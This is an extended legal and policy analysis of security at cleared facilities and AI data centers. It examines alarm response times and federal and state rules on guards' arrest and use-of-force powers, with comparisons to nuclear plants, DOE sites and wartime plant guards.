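In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an intruder sets off the alarm in a room with a Top Secret safe. The intruder then needs 10 minutes to open the safe and leave with the contents, but the responders take 15 minutes to arrive, which is within the limit for an approved container.

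| Change to the site | Time the intruder still needs (*d*) | Response time (*r*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | Responders arrive 5 minutes too late |
| Faster responders | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Responders arrive with 5 minutes to spare |
| Stronger barriers after the sensor | 16 minutes | 15 minutes | Responders arrive with 1 minute to spare |
| A sensor farther out, which detects the intruder 8 minutes sooner | 18 minutes | 15 minutes | Responders arrive with 3 minutes to spare |

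The site in the top row complies with the rule, but its responders arrive too late to stop the theft. They would know within 15 minutes that someone had robbed the safe, and could start a search and tell the government what was missing.

The same arithmetic applies to Top Secret open storage, where a contractor with security-in-depth gets 15 minutes to respond instead of five. The rationale for such allowances is that the outer layers give earlier warning. *ICS 705-1*, an intelligence community standard for SCIFs, likewise permits longer response times and less stringent construction at domestic sites with security-in-depth. But if the intruder needs 10 minutes after reaching the room, a 15-minute response is timely only if the outer layers detect the intruder more than five minutes before that point and somebody sets out at once. The layers may provide plenty of warning at some sites, but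 Section 2001.43 does not specify how much they must provide or require anyone to work out how much they do.

Standards for overseas SCIFs come closer to the engineers' method, because they set how long the barrier must hold as well as how fast the response must be. Where the material is in locked containers, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires a perimeter that resists forced entry for five minutes and a response within 15, so the rest of the delay has to come from the containers. For open storage in countries with less serious threats or less vulnerable buildings, it requires five minutes of resistance and a response within five minutes. Even there, open storage is normally allowed only if cleared Americans staff the site around the clock.

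Responders who arrive in time also have to overcome the intruders. Engineers estimate the probability of each step and multiply the two. If responders have an 80 percent chance of arriving in time and, once there, a 50 percent chance of stopping the attackers, the site has a 40 percent chance of defeating the attack. Section 117.15 sets no standard for the second probability. It requires enough guards to investigate each alarm, so the size of the force depends on the number of alarms, not on how many attackers might come. Certain nuclear sites, described in a later section, have to plan against an attacker whose strength the government defines in advance.

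The 80 percent standard for punctuality also gives little idea of what would happen in an organized attack, because the figure will come almost entirely from false alarms. Genuine break-ins at cleared facilities are presumably rare, while false alarms are common enough that the SCIF specification allows one every 30 days in each alarmed zone. The standard is still a sensible way to check that an alarm company is doing its job.

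### Rules for noticing a loss

Section 2001.43 calls for storage "designed to deter and detect unauthorized access"; stopping a raid is not a stated purpose. The construction standard, the eCFR's *Open storage areas*, requires solid doors, a combination lock on the entrance and protection against forced entry for windows near the ground. These would slow an intruder, but the standard sets no minimum time that the room must withstand an attack. It requires the walls, floor and ceiling to show visible evidence if anyone breaks through them.

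The other safeguards in § 117.15 follow the same approach. Contractors post notices that people entering or leaving may have their belongings inspected, and contractors may choose whom to inspect by random sampling. A contractor needs no further perimeter controls if technical means such as an alarm can reasonably prevent anyone from carrying classified material in or out without authority. Top Secret items carry serial numbers, and an annual inventory should reveal any that are missing. Emergency procedures should be "as simple and practical as possible". A contractor that can no longer protect its classified material at all must promptly tell the overseeing agency.

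For most government secrets, learning of a loss quickly helps a lot. Officials who learn that an enemy has a code or a war plan can change it, and engineers who learn that a radar design has leaked can start on a countermeasure. Learning that someone has copied a model's weights would help the developer find the security weakness and warn the government, but the thief would still have a working model.

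## What a guard at a cleared plant may lawfully do

Suppose a guard at a cleared plant answers an alarm and finds the intruder still in the room. According to premise 4 of the inference, this guard has powers that an ordinary licensed guard lacks. If a facility clearance gave guards those powers, the NISP rule would be the natural place to grant them.

### What Part 117 contains

A search of the full text of Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as of July 2026, found no such grant. The words "arrest" and "firearm" do not appear. "Arms" appears only in the titles of export laws, such as the Arms Export Control Act. "Weapons" appears only in descriptions of secret information, such as the definition of nuclear weapon data. "Force" appears in phrases such as "work force" and "security force personnel", and in the address of an office at Kirtland Air Force Base.

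The wording closest to a grant of arrest power is the instruction that responders should, "if possible", help catch an intruder. Responders can follow it without any new power, by calling the police and pointing out the intruder or by making the kind of arrest that state law allows anyone to make. The instruction therefore need not imply a new power of arrest, even if an agency would not assign a task that responders had no right to perform. It also applies to every kind of responder, including the engineer who answers the alarm as a last resort, and nobody supposes that it gives the engineer police powers.

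Section 117.15 calls for "trained" guards but does not specify what training they need. The briefings in § 117.12 cover espionage, insider threats, computer security and document handling, but not weapons or restraint.

The legal authorities listed at the head of Part 117 include nine executive orders, the Atomic Energy Act and the Central Intelligence Agency Act. Both statutes have sections that let certain guards carry firearms, but Part 117 does not use those sections. The purpose stated in section 117.1 is to safeguard classified information and prevent its unauthorized disclosure.

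Section 117.23 allows federal agencies to write stricter measures than the rule's own into contracts for the most sensitive programs. Such a contract could require a company to post armed guards around the clock. The company would then have to find guards who may lawfully carry guns, and it would still have to get their permits from the state.

### Why a clearance could not confer the power

Holding a stranger by force is ordinarily false imprisonment, and shooting him is ordinarily a serious crime. Both are mainly matters of state law. A guard who does either needs a legal justification from a statute or from the common law that state courts have developed.

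A facility clearance has a different legal basis, which for most companies is a contract. The contract can set the company's obligations to the government, but it cannot reduce the rights of an intruder, who never signed it, or excuse a guard from the state's criminal law. Part 117 also leaves some room for local law, since section 117.15 provides that the federal storage standards should not be read to contradict "local laws or building codes".

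FBI agents had no general authority to carry firearms or make arrests until Congress granted it in 1934, 26 years after the bureau was founded. Before then, they often had to bring along a marshal or local officer. If the Justice Department could not arm its own investigators by internal order, it is hard to see how a Defense Department rule about document security could arm a contractor's guards.

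A guard's lawyer might cite *In re Neagle* (1890) in reply. In 1889 David Neagle, a deputy US marshal, was protecting a Supreme Court justice on a journey through California when he shot and killed a man who attacked the justice. No statute specifically told marshals to guard justices, but the Supreme Court held that the executive branch could assign Neagle that duty and that California could not try him for murder. The lawyer would argue that the NISP rule likewise gives contractors' guards a federal duty.

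The analogy is weak because a contractor's guard works for a company, while Neagle was a federal officer and the Court relied partly on a statute that gave marshals the powers of a local sheriff. Even if a court extended the principle to such a guard, it would do so after the shooting, as a defense to a prosecution, and no sensible company would train its guards to rely on that defense.

Public employment does not by itself give a guard the arrest powers of a peace officer either. *Detentions and Arrests / Use of Force*, a section of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department manual, states that the county's security officers are not peace officers and can arrest only as private persons. Security assistants, a lower grade, are there to deter crime by being visible and to report suspicious activity.

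A personal clearance affects what information a guard may see, but does not add to the guard's legal powers. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a clearance as a finding that an individual is eligible for access to classified information, and defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of that information. To get access, a cleared guard must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for the job. A company may not seek clearances just to keep cleared staff on hand.

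A guard with a Top Secret clearance therefore has the same powers over an intruder as an uncleared guard on the same shift. A town police officer without a clearance may not read the classified papers in the plant's safe, but has more power over an intruder than either guard.

### Licenses and the power of arrest

The guard's powers depend on the state. California has the headquarters of most leading American AI developers, northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centers, and Texas has some of the largest new AI sites.

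California's licensing agency, the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services, sets out the rules for guards in its *Powers to Arrest and Appropriate Use of Force Training Manual* (2023). Every registered guard takes a course of about eight hours on arrest and the use of force, followed by 32 hours of training in security skills within six months. An armed guard also takes a firearms course and must have a firearms qualification card on hand whenever carrying a gun. Much of the eight-hour course concerns limits, such as restrictions on searches and the guard's personal liability. (A 2025 amendment kept the course at about eight hours, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.)

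California has a separate category, the "proprietary private security officer", for unarmed, uniformed officers who work for a single employer. A developer can still employ armed guards directly, but they have to meet the same firearms requirements as guards from a security firm.

A gun permit does not give a guard the power to arrest. Under section 837 of the California Penal Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, any private person may arrest someone for an offense committed or attempted in the arrester's presence, or for a felony committed elsewhere. An arrest based on reasonable suspicion about who committed a felony is lawful only if the felony was "in fact committed".

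Those words put much of the risk of a mistake on the guard. A police officer who has good reason to believe that a felony took place is protected even if it did not, but a guard who makes the same mistake may have made an unlawful arrest. The Orange County Sheriff's Department's *Constitutional Policing Update* (2024), which treats guards and ordinary citizens alike, gives an easier test that requires only probable cause for a felony. But the bulletin guides deputies on handling the call, and a court would apply the statute if the guard were later sued.

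The California Supreme Court has applied the private-person standard even to an off-duty police officer, because he was working as a security guard at the time. 247 Guard Training's *Advanced Arrest, Search & Seizure* quotes the court's explanation that a private citizen's authority to arrest "is more limited than that of a peace officer".

After the arrest, the guard has to hand the person over to a peace officer. The Esfandi Law Firm warns that a private person who uses more than minimal, proportionate force risks lawsuits and criminal charges. *Private Persons Arrests*, a policy of the Shasta County sheriff in northern California, tells deputies to discourage private people from using force to make an arrest unless someone is in immediate danger.

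Virginia gives some guards more power than this. The Code of Virginia's *Limitation on powers of registered armed security officers* lets an armed guard from a licensed security firm make an arrest for any offense committed in the guard's presence on premises the firm has a contract to protect. The guard also counts as an "arresting officer" under the state's law on summonses. The legislature first gave registered guards a power of this kind in 1976. Under the same section, registration alone does not authorize anyone to carry a concealed weapon or act as a conservator of the peace, an old title for a person with powers to keep order.

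The section does not cover unarmed guards, who have only an ordinary citizen's power of arrest. It also does not seem to cover guards a developer employs directly, since it applies to firms "contracted to protect" a site. Guards outside the section would have to rely on the common law. *Citizen's Arrest in Virginia*, by the Virginia law firm Sands Anderson, notes that far fewer cases deal with citizens' arrests than with arrests by the police, so a developer's lawyers would have little precedent to guide them.

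Texas allows anyone to arrest a person who commits a felony, or an offense against the public peace, in their presence or view (Code of Criminal Procedure, article 14.01). It separately licenses armed guards as "commissioned security officers," but the commission is essentially just permission to work with a gun.

### Removing people and using force

Whoever lawfully possesses land or a building may decide who comes in, and this is the power that guards most often use on the possessor's behalf. They can turn visitors away, tell trespassers to leave and generally use reasonable force to remove those who refuse. If a developer rents space in someone else's data center, the lease should specify which company can order people out of each room.

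Every state also allows people to defend themselves and others. The details vary, but guards may generally use deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent imminent death or serious injury. This right does not depend on a guard's license, and other employees have it too.

The usual American rule permits reasonable force, but not deadly force, to protect property alone, and the three states apply it differently.

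| State | Deadly force to protect property alone | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| California | Not allowed; the crime must threaten death or serious injury | *People v. Ceballos* (1974), interpreting Penal Code § 197 |
| Virginia | Not allowed for movable property, and neither is threatening someone with a deadly weapon | *Commonwealth v. Alexander* (2000) |
| Texas | Allowed against certain crimes, including burglary and theft at night, if other conditions hold | Penal Code § 9.42 |

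California courts permit deadly force in fewer cases than the wording of the state's statute suggests. Section 197 lists resisting a felony among the justifications for killing. In *Ceballos*, a man had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage door, and it hit an unarmed teenager who had come to steal. The state's supreme court upheld the man's conviction for assault. It reasoned that the old rule allowing people to kill to stop a felony dated from a time when nearly all felonies were violent and carried the death penalty, and that a burglary that threatens nobody's life does not justify deadly force.

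In *Alexander*, a car owner pointed an unloaded rifle at a man who had come to repossess the car, and Virginia's supreme court held that he had no right to do that to protect personal property. An armed guard in Virginia who draws a pistol only to make a thief put down a computer may therefore be committing an offense.

Texas is the exception. Section 9.42 can justify deadly force to stop someone who is escaping with property right after a burglary. The person using it must reasonably believe that deadly force is immediately necessary. They must also reasonably believe either that nothing else would protect or recover the property, or that lesser force would expose someone to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. Section 9.43 extends the justification to people who protect someone else's property, which would include many guards. Both sections apply the same way whether or not the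 property is classified.

### Inspections at the gate

Cleared plants often inspect bags. Section 117.15(a)(3), in the eCFR, treats inspection mainly as a matter of notice rather than as a police power. The contractor must post warning signs, except where the chance of access to classified material is remote, and must limit inspections to buildings or areas where classified work is done.

The signs support an argument from consent, because a person who reads one and enters anyway has accepted a condition of entry. The guard can turn away a visitor who refuses the condition at the entrance, and the company can usually discipline an employee who refuses it, depending on the employment contract and any union agreement.

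A refusal on the way out is harder to handle. The visitor has already had the chance to take something, but can still withdraw consent, and the posted notice does not authorize a guard to take the bag by force. The guard can ask again, write down the visitor's name and call the police. To hold the visitor, the guard needs grounds for an arrest under state law, and refusing to open a bag is not by itself a crime. California and many other states let merchants briefly detain people they have good reason to suspect of shoplifting, but a data center generally cannot use that privilege because it has no merchandise on display.

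Section 117.15 tells contractors to "seek legal advice" when they draw up these procedures, and one reason may be the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and normally restrains only the government. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to private railroads that tested their workers for drugs under federal regulations, because the government had done so much to encourage the tests. A contractor that searches people because a federal rule calls for it could face the same argument. If the argument succeeded, the Fourth Amendment would limit the guards' searches without giving them any new powers.

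### A stolen drive

A guard might see an unarmed intruder walk out of a server room at night with a classified drive, threatening nobody. In California, entering a building to steal is burglary, and prosecutors can charge burglary of a commercial building as a felony or a misdemeanor. According to Point of View, a legal journal for California police and prosecutors, the person making an arrest must have witnessed the crime only if it is an infraction or can be charged only as a misdemeanor. So the guard can probably treat the burglary as a felony when making the arrest, and has also seen the theft.

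The guard may block the exit, make an arrest, and use reasonable force to hold the intruder. In California and Virginia the guard may not shoot, even if the intruder is about to escape with the drive for good. In Texas the guard might be justified in shooting if the conditions in section 9.42 are met. The Texas statute covers "land or tangible, movable property", so it fits a stolen drive much better than weights copied over a network.

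Police would not have much more freedom in this situation. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), an officer had shot an unarmed fifteen-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after taking ten dollars and a purse in a burglary. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars police from using deadly force against a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the person poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others.

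A guard would have trouble arguing that the drive itself poses such a threat, because self-defense law applies to imminent harm. If the drive held the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, its theft might eventually lead to far more deaths than an ordinary armed robbery. For that to happen, somebody would have to run the model, get useful help from it, make the weapon and use it, and the authorities would have chances to intervene. A jury might sympathize with the guard, but a developer could not responsibly tell its guards to shoot on that theory unless a statute authorized it.

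Classifying the drive would do little to expand the guard's authority to fire, because in most states that depends on how dangerous the thief is to the people in the room, which classification would not change. It would probably expose the thief to heavier federal charges, though stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime.

### An armed intruder

If the intruder points a gun at the guard or a technician, the guard may shoot in all three states under the ordinary law of self-defense and defense of others, as long as the guard's belief in the danger is reasonable and the force is necessary. The guard needs no special authority for this, so people who picture a gunfight at a data center may overestimate how much a private guard's lack of police powers matters.

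The guard may shoot only while the danger lasts. If the intruder drops the gun and runs off with the drive, the legal position of a guard in California or Virginia is about the same as in the previous case. If the intruder keeps the gun while running, the guard may have a better claim that other people are still in danger, and courts would look closely at what the guard knew and how quickly it happened.

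Having the right to fight does not oblige a guard to do so. California's Bureau of Security and Investigative Services titles the section of its guard training manual on active shootings "Run, Hide, Fight", the order of priorities that American employers commonly teach office workers. The manual also has a section called "Observe and Report". A security firm may give its guards more demanding orders and better training, but a license does not guarantee that a guard will hold a door against attackers with rifles. State law may also limit which weapons the guard can have.

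### Pursuit beyond the fence

If the thief escapes over the fence and the guard follows, the guard can no longer rely on the owner's right to exclude people, which ends at the property line. The guard still has the power of arrest, but states differ on how far it extends.

Section 837 of California's Penal Code has no geographical limit, so a guard who saw the theft can in principle arrest the thief down the street. But the state defines a security guard as someone who protects people or property "on or about the premises" of the customer or employer, or while accompanying the people being protected. A guard who drives across town with a pistol fits that definition less well, and has no right to run red lights or make other drivers pull over.

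The Code of Virginia grants armed guards their extra power only "while at a location which the business is contracted to protect". Outside that location, a guard probably has no more than the common-law power of any citizen. The best course in either state is usually to keep the thief in sight from a safe distance and tell the police where to go. That may be good enough for a stolen laptop, but it works poorly for a drive whose contents an accomplice could upload from the car.

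### Guards with a state commission

Some private guards have much wider powers than these because they hold a commission under state law as special police, company police or something similar. A few of them may well work at cleared plants, but their powers come from the commission, not from the facility clearance.

In Virginia, a company that does business in the state, or the owner of a site, can seek such a commission by asking a circuit court to appoint special conservators of the peace. The applicant must show that the security of the property or the peace requires the appointment. The judge's order sets out where the conservator may act. Under the Code of Virginia, the order may also allow the conservator to pursue and arrest a suspect outside that area, up to a distance the order must specify. A conservator could therefore lawfully carry out a pursuit for which an ordinary guard would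 have little legal support.

Virginia keeps some control over special conservators of the peace. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Regulations Relating to Special Conservator of the Peace* set up a registration system and separately define conservators who carry a gun or have one within immediate reach. The order appointing a conservator must require them to comply with the federal and state constitutions, and it may not describe them as a law-enforcement officer.

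North Carolina, which also has many large data centers, goes further. Its Company Police Act lets a private company set up a certified police agency whose officers have the arrest powers of local police on the company's property. California's Penal Code gives arrest powers to security officers at certain kinds of institution, such as private universities that have an agreement with local law enforcement, but not to those at AI developers.

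A developer with a data center in Virginia could apply for conservators today, whether or not it held a clearance or classified files. The need to protect valuable model weights might persuade a judge, and a contract for classified work might make the application a little stronger. But the judge would be acting under Virginia law, so if the site later lost its facility clearance, the conservators would keep their powers until the order expired or the court revoked it.

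## Private and contractor-run sites whose guards do have special authority

Virginia's special conservators of the peace get their powers from a state court, but the guards at a nuclear fuel plant near Lynchburg, Virginia, have a federal permission that no state court could give them. They work for BWX Technologies (BWXT), a private company that makes reactor fuel for the Navy. BWXT's plant is one of several sites that help show where guards get special authority, since a facility clearance does not provide it.

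### Private plants with weapons-usable uranium

The BWXT and Nuclear Fuel Services plants, now part of the same corporate group, are both private property. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc., Erwin, TN* (2010) places the Nuclear Fuel Services plant on the company's own site in Tennessee. Both plants hold uranium enriched enough for a bomb, and both need a license from the commission. BWXT's license dates from 1956, according to an order the commission issued after the attacks of September 2001.

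The NRC's strictest rules apply to a "formula quantity" of such material, also called Category I. The formula counts the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent, and gives extra weight to two other materials:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A plant is in Category I if it has 5,000 formula grams or more, the equivalent of five kilograms of uranium-235 or two kilograms of plutonium.

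A Category I plant has to plan against a design basis threat, a group of attackers whose abilities the NRC defines. The public description, in 10 CFR 73.1, covers well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die. They may arrive in several teams with automatic weapons and explosives, and an employee may be helping them. The NRC does not publish the number of attackers, but the plant's managers know what their guards must be able to defeat.

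The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a set of amendments proposed in June, describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors. RAND's SL5 concerns operations by the most capable states, so a data center with a guard force as strong as BWXT's would not necessarily meet SL5.

Guards at Category I plants also run drills, sometimes against a mock adversary team. The June proposal would cut the required exercises from four a year to at most three. Each shift would still take part in at least two tactical drills a year and a force-on-force exercise every three years. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh said the existing regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability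 to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the plan is meant to save reactor owners money and would make nuclear plants easier to attack. The NRC had planned to publish the final rule on November 23, 2026, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

### Permission to hold forbidden weapons

Guards who must defeat attackers armed with automatic weapons may need guns that private citizens cannot legally have. Congress addressed this in 2005 by adding section 161A to the Atomic Energy Act. *Use of firearms by security personnel* (2014), the U.S. Code version of that section, lets the NRC authorize a licensee's guards to possess and use certain weapons even where state, local and some federal laws prohibit it. The guards must pass a federal background check and complete any training the NRC requires, and the weapons must be necessary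 for their official duties.

The NRC grants this permission in two forms. Stand-alone preemption authority covers guns and magazines that a state bans or restricts, such as semiautomatic assault weapons. Combined authority also covers "enhanced weapons", which are machine guns, short-barreled rifles and short-barreled shotguns.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Preemption Authority, Enhanced Weapons Authority, and Firearms Background Checks* (2023) uses hypothetical plants to explain the difference between stand-alone and combined authority. A plant has a reason to apply for stand-alone authority if its state bans the semiautomatic rifles its guards already carry, but not if the state allows them. In either state, the plant would need combined authority to get machine guns. Neither kind of authority covers grenades, missiles or rifles above .50 caliber.

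Applying is voluntary, but a plant has to show a need, usually by documenting that state or local law keeps it from getting firearms its approved security plan requires. The NRC's staff doubted that registration or permit procedures alone would typically be burdensome enough to show a need.

Section 161A took effect only in 2009, when the NRC published guidelines that the attorney general had approved. Ten licensees later asked for stand-alone authority. Two withdrew, and the NRC approved the other eight, at seven sites, through individual orders in 2015 and 2016. The general rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) took effect in April 2023, almost 18 years after Congress passed the act.

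BWXT was the first of the eight. It applied in April 2014, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2015) approved its request in August 2015 but did not extend the approval to enhanced weapons. The NRC's chairman, Burns (2015), wrote to Virginia's governor to announce the decision. He did not ask for the governor's consent, because section 161A lets the NRC override state firearms laws without it.

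The other approvals went to power stations, including FitzPatrick, Nine Mile Point and Ginna in New York, and Diablo Canyon and San Onofre in California (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2016). Both states have strict gun laws, which is probably why plants there applied. Nuclear Fuel Services could apply too, but does not seem to have been among the eight.

Section 73.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws*, now makes both permissions available to four classes of licensee: power reactors, most Category I facilities, spent nuclear fuel storage, and spent nuclear fuel shipments. An AI developer falls into none of these classes, even if it buys electricity from a nearby reactor. The NRC can designate more classes, but section 161A covers only companies that hold an NRC license or certificate.

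The rule also limits where guards can take enhanced weapons. They may take a machine gun off the site to train, to escort a shipment or to have it repaired. Any other removal, including to chase a thief, counts as a transfer, which needs advance approval from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives.

### No power of arrest

Section 161A covers the transfer, receipt, possession, transport, import and use of weapons, but it does not give guards the power to arrest people. A guard at Lynchburg who catches someone with stolen uranium has to rely on Virginia law to hold that person, as a guard at any other private plant would.

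Section 161A sets aside laws that prohibit the use of certain guns, but murder statutes prohibit killing people with any weapon. This weakens any argument that a guard's permission to "use" a rifle includes permission to shoot a thief. Section 73.15 also refers to other provisions for the rules on force. For Category I plants, those rules are in 10 CFR 73.46, which requires companies to instruct guards to meet force with enough force to counter it, including deadly force when a guard reasonably believes it necessary in self-defense or to defend others. State law generally allows deadly force on those grounds already.

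The federal government requires these guards to be ready to defend bomb material in a battle, and may let them have better weapons, but it leaves their right to arrest and shoot mostly to the states. Arizona, where the Palo Verde nuclear power station is, has a statute that lets armed guards at commercial nuclear power stations detain people they reasonably suspect of certain crimes there, and use deadly force to prevent a list of serious ones. Arizona would have had little reason to pass this law if nuclear material already gave guards such powers.

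### The Energy Department's guards

Guards at the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories have much broader powers. The federal government owns most of these sites, including Los Alamos, where OpenAI's o3 runs on the Venado supercomputer. Private contractors usually employ the guards. Their powers come from section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2201(k), which the Department of Energy (2015) summarizes in a notice about its rules. The energy secretary may authorize contractors' employees to carry firearms on duty, and those employees may arrest people without a warrant for federal crimes involving government property in the department's custody.

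Section 161k covers contractor employees who protect property under US jurisdiction that is at facilities "owned by or contracted to the United States" or being transported to or from them. They can arrest a person for a federal offense committed in their presence, or on reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed a federal felony. The second ground gives them more protection against honest mistakes than a private guard has in California. The offense must involve government property or violate the Atomic Energy Act, and the suspect must be in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it.

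The detailed rules are in 10 CFR Part 1047 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). It defines a citizen's arrest as one that state law allows anyone to make, and a "protective force officer" as someone the department has authorized to carry firearms under section 161k. Under these rules, an officer who makes an arrest should hand the person over to federal agents or local police as soon as practicable, and should generally question the person only for security or safety reasons.

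Part 1047 applies to officers who protect nuclear material, classified matter, nuclear facilities and related property. Secrets are therefore among the things these guards may carry guns to defend, and a site could hold no uranium and still have guards with federal arrest powers. But classified matter is missing from the list of things that can justify deadly force. Section 1047.7 allows officers to shoot, if no lesser means will do, in these cases:

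- to defend themselves, or to prevent serious crimes against other people;
- to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of a nuclear weapon;
- to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of nuclear material, at a site or in a shipment with more than a specified amount;
- to catch someone who has committed one of these offenses, or who poses a significant threat of death or serious injury while escaping.

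If the unarmed thief in the previous section took the classified drive from a server room at Los Alamos, a protective force officer could arrest the thief under federal law and give chase beyond the fence. The officer could not shoot merely to save the drive, but might lawfully fire if the thief were carrying a few kilograms of plutonium. Both assets may be classified government property, so the difference has to come from the danger of the material, which the regulation names.

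The Energy Department has its own design basis threat, most of which is secret, and its guards can have heavier weapons than BWXT's guards. At Y-12, a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department has deployed rotary machine guns on vehicles. The law that keeps new machine guns from private buyers exempts guns held under the authority of the United States, so these guards do not need section 161A.

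Y-12 is also the site of the best-known failure of such a force. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outer wall of the building that stores the highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at the concrete before a guard confronted them. The guards had the legal power they needed, but they had become used to false alarms, some cameras were broken, and the first response was slow.

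### Oil reserves and space centers

Guards of government property can have special authority even where there is no nuclear danger. The Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores the government's emergency supply of crude oil in underground caverns in Texas and Louisiana. The oil is neither nuclear nor secret, yet its guards have federal powers of arrest. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (1991), which rests on a statute that Congress passed for the reserve.

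Guards who work for NASA's contractors can have similar powers. Under the U.S. Code, they may arrest people without a warrant if NASA has authorized them to carry firearms, but only while protecting property that the United States owns, leases or controls. A guard who moved to the same company's commercial factory would lose that power there, even if the factory had a facility clearance.

In both cases, Congress was protecting the government's own property and specified which guards could make arrests. Neither statute requires the property to be classified.

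### Defense plants that the government owns

Guards at government-owned sites do not always have special authority. Private companies run several Army-owned ammunition plants, including Radford in Virginia and Lake City in Missouri. These plants make or handle explosives and propellants. Federal law generally bars the Defense Department from hiring private guards for its installations, but it exempts government-owned, contractor-operated plants, so the company that runs the plant can hire its own guards.

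Warning signs on military fences commonly cite 50 U.S.C. 797, a provision of the Internal Security Act of 1950. It makes willful violation of certain security regulations a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison. The regulations can cover entry, the removal of people, guard service, fire hazards and protection against sabotage. Officials must post the regulations where people will see them.

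Section 797 covers property under the Defense Department's jurisdiction, administration, or custody. That includes an Army ammunition plant run by a company but not a contractor's own factory, even if the factory has a clearance, although military equipment inside it might be covered. On covered property, the section makes some trespasses and rule violations federal crimes, which gives federal officers and prosecutors more offenses to enforce. It does not authorize a contractor's guards to carry guns or arrest anyone, and it does not specify what kind of attack guards must be able to defeat.

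A different statute, 10 U.S.C. 2672, lets the defense secretary authorize the department's military and civilian personnel to carry firearms and make arrests on its property. A contractor's guards are not department personnel, so unless they hold some other federal or state commission, they have the powers of private guards and the weapons that state law and their contract allow. The explosives at Radford and the uranium at Y-12 are both government property, but Congress has not passed an equivalent of section 161k for Radford's guards.

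### Missiles and explosives at private sites

Some defense contractors store portable missiles, machine guns, grenades or military explosives on their own premises. The Pentagon calls these "sensitive" conventional arms, ammunition and explosives, mainly because of the harm they could do in the hands of criminals or terrorists. A rifle can be sensitive in this sense even if no part of it is classified.

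A clause in the contract requires the company to follow DoDM 5100.76, a Defense Department manual that sorts the items into four risk categories. Ready-to-use shoulder-fired missiles are in the highest category, and pistols and ordinary rifles are in the lowest. Requirements for locks, alarms, patrols and responders increase with the risk category and can include armed guards. The company must also admit inspectors from DCSA, the agency that oversees most facility clearances.

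These rules come much closer than the NISP rule to premise 3 of the inference, a federal demand for armed protection at a private site. They apply because the weapons are dangerous, so a company with classified drawings of a missile but no missiles would not have to follow them. They do not satisfy premise 4, because they too bind the company by contract and leave the guards' powers to state law. A guard with a pistol and a state permit could protect Army machine guns without being authorized to fire them. The manual sets its requirements mainly by the type of item, and the public version contains nothing like the NRC's design basis threat.

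### Plant guards in the Second World War

The United States gave many factory guards military status during the Second World War. In December 1941, five days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorized the War and Navy Departments to guard factories and utilities important to national defense. The Army needed its soldiers elsewhere, so in 1942 it began enrolling the companies' own guards as auxiliary military police. At its height, the program had about 200,000 guards, by the usual estimate.

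The companies, most of them private, still hired the guards and paid their wages. The Army supervised the guards' training and could take command of them in an emergency. The guards agreed to come under the Articles of War, the military's criminal code, so one who abandoned his post could in principle face a court-martial. The program was mainly meant to prevent sabotage of war production, and it covered plants because of what they made, whether or not the work was secret.

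Most of this added to the guards' duties, but it is harder to establish how far it added to their powers over an intruder. At the Jones & Laughlin steelworks in Cleveland, the guards were also deputized as city policemen, which suggests that their military status did not give them every power their employer wanted them to have. That status also did not automatically give them special weapons.

The Army began releasing plants from the program before the war ended. In 1947 the Supreme Court held in two cases, one about the Cleveland steelworks, that militarized guards had kept the right to bargain with their employers through a union, because they had remained the companies' employees.

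The program seems to have rested on the president's wartime powers and the Articles of War, without a statute written for plant guards. It is therefore the closest thing to a case of the executive branch changing private guards' status by its own order. A government that tried this today, in peacetime, would probably need authorization from Congress and would have to contend with later decisions such as *Reid v. Covert* (1957), in which the Supreme Court refused to let the military try soldiers' civilian dependents for capital crimes in peacetime.

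### What the authority follows

The table compares these sites with an ordinary cleared plant and with private laboratories that hold dangerous germs such as anthrax.

| Site | Owner | Dangerous material | Official secrets | Special authority for contractor or company guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWXT's fuel plant | Private | Yes | Yes | Weapons only (section 161A) |
| Diablo Canyon and similar reactors | Mostly private | Yes | Few or none | Weapons only (section 161A) |
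| Los Alamos, Y-12 | Government | Yes | Yes | Arms, arrest and a wider right to use deadly force (section 161k) |
| Strategic Petroleum Reserve | Government | Crude oil | No | Arms and arrest (its own statute) |
| Army ammunition plants | Government | Yes | Some | None from section 797 |
| Contractors' stores of missiles and explosives | Private | Yes | Some | None |
| Laboratories with dangerous germs | Often private | Yes | Usually no | None |
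| Ordinary cleared plant | Usually private | Not usually | Yes | None |

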